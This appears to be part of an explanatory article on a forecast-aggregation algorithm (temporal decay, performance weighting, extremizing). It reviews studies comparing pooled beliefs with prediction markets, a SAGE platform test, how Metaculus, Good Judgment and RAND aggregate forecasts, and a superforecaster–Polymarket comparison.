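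In the published version, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, the researchers' method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the dataset. This happened much more often when some forecasts were above the base rate and others below it. In the two datasets that the 2017 version describes, the forecasters were three statistical models predicting loan defaults or faulty used cars from the same records. People who read different news and work alone probably have less information in common, so the high figures may not apply to them.

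## Later tests of the algorithm and its use on other platforms

Dana and colleagues tested the algorithm on traders in the same market, who shared a good deal of information because they all saw its prices. In the tournament's third year, the Good Judgment Project's 535 traders had to state the probability of the event, from 0 to 100, before they could place an order. The researchers used the algorithm to combine these probabilities and compared the result with the last trading price at midnight each day.

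In the 2017 experiment, the poll forecasters who beat the market had worked in teams, while the traders worked alone. In this study, the same people supplied both kinds of forecast at the same moment, while seeing the same prices. Because they had seen those prices, the study shows what asking traders for their beliefs adds to a market, but not how well a poll would do without a market.

The traders earned nothing for stating accurate beliefs, but most seem to have taken the question seriously. Only 16% of orders would have lost money by the trader's own estimate, as when a trader bought at $65 after stating a probability of 45%. The figure was 13% for orders that opened a new position and 28% for orders that reversed an old one, where a trader may accept a poor price to lock in a profit. Traders with more accurate beliefs also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.55.

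### What each step added

The researchers set the extremizing exponent to 2 and added the steps one at a time:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple mean of beliefs | 0.283 |
| Latest 20% of beliefs | 0.249 |
| Latest 20%, weighted by forecaster | 0.217 |
| Latest 20%, weighted and extremized | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of market price and the full algorithm's forecast | 0.210 |

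The market was much more accurate than the simple mean of the beliefs, as it had been in 2017. Dropping old beliefs closed more than half of the gap, and weighting the forecasters made the combined beliefs more accurate than the market. Each of these steps lowered the score by more than 0.03, while extremizing lowered it by only 0.007.

Extremizing can still be important in other settings. Satopää and colleagues found that it could do about as well alone as in any combination, so the steps evidently correct some of the same error, and the step added last is credited only with reducing the error that remains. This crowd may also have needed less extremizing, because the traders shared the information in the prices and the steep weights had already given most of the influence to a few people with good records. Extremizing the market prices did not make them more accurate.

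It is unclear what the weights were based on. The paper's description of the method mentions only past accuracy, but the caption to the graph of these results also lists update frequency, and the notes to two tables mention "frequency weights". Part of the improvement from 0.249 to 0.217 may therefore come from weighting by update frequency.

The full algorithm's lead over prices was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). If the two methods were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. Dana and colleagues report the lead as a 12% reduction in error, but their published scores, 0.227 for prices and 0.210 for the algorithm, give about 7%. The 12% is probably the mistake, because the scores match the probabilities that they say each method in effect gave the right answer, 66.3% and 67.6%. They issued a correction in May 2019, but it concerns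 only a graph of prices against beliefs.

Averaging the price with the algorithm's forecast gave stronger evidence. The average beat the price on 85% of the questions, and the difference was significant (p = 0.004). It scored the same as the algorithm alone, but it stayed closer to the price, so its advantage over the price varied less from question to question.

Some of this improvement follows from the arithmetic of the Brier score. The average of two forecasts always beats the midpoint of their scores by half the squared difference between the forecasts. The midpoint here is 0.2185, so a score of 0.210 implies that prices and combined beliefs typically differed by about 13 percentage points. But averaging would not have improved on the prices alone if the beliefs had been much less accurate.

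The gain from averaging shows that this market was not efficient in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's sense. Dana and colleagues conclude that the beliefs contained information that market prices did not reflect. One possible objection is that the last price reflects a single trade, which may be a poor one, and that an average of several recent trades would have been a stronger benchmark.

### Why polls can match markets

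A market has two advantages over a simple mean, because old opinions drop out of the price and successful traders gain influence over it. In this market, the ten most active people placed a third of the orders and accounted for 44% of the shares ordered. The algorithm's first two steps give a poll much the same advantages, and were enough to make the combined beliefs as accurate as the market's prices.

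The algorithm did better than prices early in a question's life and slightly worse later on:

| | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half: prices | 0.271 | 0.021 | 0.249 |
| First half: beliefs | 0.232 | 0.014 | 0.283 |
| First half: average of both | 0.240 | 0.008 | 0.268 |
| Second half: prices | 0.185 | 0.019 | 0.334 |
| Second half: beliefs | 0.191 | 0.031 | 0.341 |
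| Second half: average of both | 0.181 | 0.014 | 0.333 |

Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often the events happened, so lower is better. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, so higher is better. The Brier score is calibration error minus discrimination, plus a constant that is the same for every method (about 0.5 here).

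In the first half, most of the beliefs' lead came from discrimination. In the second half, they still discriminated slightly better than prices, but their overconfidence reduced their accuracy by more than the better discrimination improved it. An exponent of 2 was probably too high by then. Forecasters who have seen most of the news have less reason for caution, so a platform could lower the exponent as a question's closing date approaches.

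Thin trading also hurt prices. Dana and colleagues measured it by the spread, the gap between the highest price that any buyer offers and the lowest that any seller will accept. They estimated how much worse prices would score than beliefs on a given day:

−0.042 + 0.197 × spread + 0.014 × months until the question resolves

The spread is measured as a share of the contract's $100 payout, so a $10 spread counts as 0.1. On the last day of a question with almost no spread, prices are more accurate than beliefs by 0.042. With no spread, beliefs are more accurate when the question has more than three months left. With a $10 spread, that threshold falls to about seven weeks, and with a spread of more than about $21, beliefs are more accurate even on the last day. These thresholds are rough because they come from one small market.

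The researchers tested two explanations for the market's weakness on distant events. Traders might not want to tie up money for months in an expensive contract on a likely outcome, which would keep prices too far from 0 and 1. That should mainly hurt calibration, but the market's larger shortfall was in discrimination. Both methods also overestimated how often events would happen. For example, when early prices were between 41% and 50%, the events happened only about a quarter of the time.

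The other explanation was that some well-informed people had posted orders that nobody accepted. About 9,000 of the 46,168 orders never led to a trade, so they could not move the last price, even though they expressed a belief. Adding those beliefs to the algorithm did not make it more accurate, early or late. The useful extra information therefore came from people whose trades went through.

A trade may reveal less than a stated probability. Someone who buys one contract at $60 could believe that the chance is 65% or 95%, and the price is $60 in either case. In theory the more confident trader keeps buying until the price rises, but that takes money, attention and willing sellers. In a poll, forecasters state the probability directly. The study did not test this explanation, but it would explain why stated beliefs were most useful when few people were trading.

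An organisation that already runs a market could get much of the benefit by asking for beliefs only at the start of each question. Dana and colleagues simulated a forecast that averaged prices with beliefs during a question's first 30 days and used prices alone after that. It scored 0.218 and achieved about half the improvement that came from using beliefs throughout, although it used them on only 30% of the days.

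### The test on SAGE

Huang and colleagues used the algorithm as the baseline on SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events), a platform that combined human forecasts with those of three statistical models. The data covered 375 questions and 98,258 forecasts from 2,240 people. Many were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who earned $16 for two hours of work regardless of their accuracy. The algorithm treated the statistical models as three more forecasters, each with its own track record.

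| Method | Mean Brier score | Best quarter: at or below | Median | Worst quarter: at or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal decay only | 0.321 | 0.126 | 0.249 | 0.432 |
| Decay and extremizing | 0.319 | 0.088 | 0.212 | 0.422 |
| Decay, extremizing and performance weighting | 0.304 | 0.073 | 0.192 | 0.419 |
| Trained attention model | 0.251 | 0.037 | 0.173 | 0.382 |

Extremizing lowered the median error by 15% but hardly changed the mean. It improved the typical forecast and made the worst ones considerably worse, and these effects almost cancelled out in the mean.

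Performance weighting then reduced the mean score by about 5%, compared with 13% for the weighting step in the 2019 study. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the SAGE questions had up to five possible answers and the crowd was very different. Still, they suggest that a platform shouldn't expect to match the Good Judgment Project's gains.

The attention model, a neural network that learns how much weight to give each forecast, had a mean score 17% lower than the full algorithm's. For each forecast, the network combines the stated probabilities with a learned profile of the forecaster and facts about the crowd, such as its size and how much its members disagree. The more closely this combination matches the wording of the question and the date, the more weight the forecast gets. The network can therefore weight the same person differently on different subjects, which the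 algorithm cannot do.

However, identifying the forecasters helped only a little. On questions with both human and machine forecasts, the network scored 0.290 with the forecasters' identities and 0.303 without them. With human forecasts alone, it scored 0.297 with identities and 0.303 without. Adding the statistical models helped only if the network could distinguish them from people.

The size of the network's lead is uncertain because of how the researchers split the data. They trained each method on four fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest, but they do not report separating the questions by date. A forecaster's record could therefore include questions that resolved later than the one being tested. The network might also have been trained on a question about a closing price in one month and tested on a nearly identical question about another month, since the researchers found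 clusters of such questions in their data. On a live platform, later outcomes would not be available. The 2019 study was stricter because it scored each trader only on questions that had already resolved.

### Which platforms use the steps

These two studies are the clearest examples of the algorithm being reused. Atanasov co-wrote both, and both cite the 2017 paper as their source. Public platforms describe their methods in much less detail.

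Good Judgment, the project's commercial spin-off, sells forecasts by superforecasters and tells clients that they benefit from the "externally validated forecasting methodology" behind the project's success. That methodology included training, teamwork and the selection of talented people as well as the algorithm, and the company doesn't specify a formula there. The company also runs Good Judgment Open, a public site where anyone can forecast and see how accurate they were. These scores make it possible to give more weight to accurate forecasters, but they don't establish that the site's combined forecast does so.

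Metaculus has two methods that resemble parts of the algorithm. It describes its main forecast, the Community Prediction, as a "median of user forecasts weighted by recency". Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* likewise describes a "time-weighted aggregation" of everyone's forecasts. The Community Prediction therefore uses temporal decay but not performance weighting or extremizing, though a median needs less extremizing than a mean would.

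The other method, the Metaculus Prediction, is closer to the Good Judgment Project's. According to *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, it is a proprietary algorithm that weights forecasters by past performance and extremizes the result. Metaculus could easily have arrived at these ideas independently of the project, because researchers had studied all of them before 2017.

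The RAND Forecasting Initiative planned to adopt performance weighting, but there is no record that it did. The programme began as Foretell at Georgetown University and became INFER at the University of Maryland, whose research laboratory ARLIS described the consensus as an average. ARLIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about using crowdsourced forecasting to “augment collective intelligence”* gives the example of three people who forecast 80%, 65% and 90%. The laboratory recalculated the average whenever somebody updated. Recalculating replaces that person's old forecast, but it does not discount the forecasts of people who never return, as temporal decay would.

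INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* said that the simple mean was only a start and that people with the best track records would later get more weight. RAND relaunched the platform in September 2024, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) repeated this almost word for word. The platform had already been running for years under other names, whereas a simple mean is a sensible start for a new platform, where nobody has a track record yet.

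RAND did use track records to choose people, inviting strong performers to become "Pros", who received a monthly stipend to keep forecasting. It also advised participants that the most accurate forecasters tend to update more often than average, in line with Atanasov's research, but did not describe update frequency as part of the weighting. The programme has ended. The RAND Forecasting Initiative archive lists 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 298 scored questions, but not the method the platform used to calculate the crowd's forecast.

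### Comparisons with real-money markets

The traders in the 2019 study competed for status, not money, so busy markets with large stakes might have beaten the algorithm. Dana and colleagues doubt that money or more trading would have made much difference. They cite play-money markets that have done well. They also cite Paul Tetlock (not the Good Judgment Project's Philip Tetlock), who found in a 2008 paper on real-money markets that heavier trading can bring in naive participants just when news arrives, which pushes prices further from their proper value.

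In 2026, Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* directly compared superforecasters with Polymarket, a large real-money exchange, on 25 interest-rate meetings of the US, European, British and Japanese central banks. Each forecast gave probabilities that the bank would raise, hold or cut its rate. Over 1,756 daily forecasts, the superforecasters' average score was 0.135 and Polymarket's was 0.159 (lower is better), and the superforecasters scored better on 76% of days. With each meeting weighted equally, however long its forecasts had been open, the averages were 0.102 for the superforecasters and 0.126 for Polymarket.

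Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which sells the superforecasters' predictions. The comparison used every meeting and day for which both sides had forecasts, which makes it harder to pick favourable cases. The sample size of 1,756 days is misleading, because forecasts for the same meeting change little from one day to the next and the same economic news affects all four banks. The evidence amounts to 25 outcomes at most. Karvetski reports no significance test.

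Even if the lead is real, it is weak evidence of how well the algorithm works, because superforecasters are an elite group while Polymarket's traders are whoever chooses to bet, and Karvetski doesn't explain how Good Judgment combined its forecasts. A fair test of the algorithm would randomly assign people to a poll or a real-money market, as the 2017 experiment did with a play-money market.
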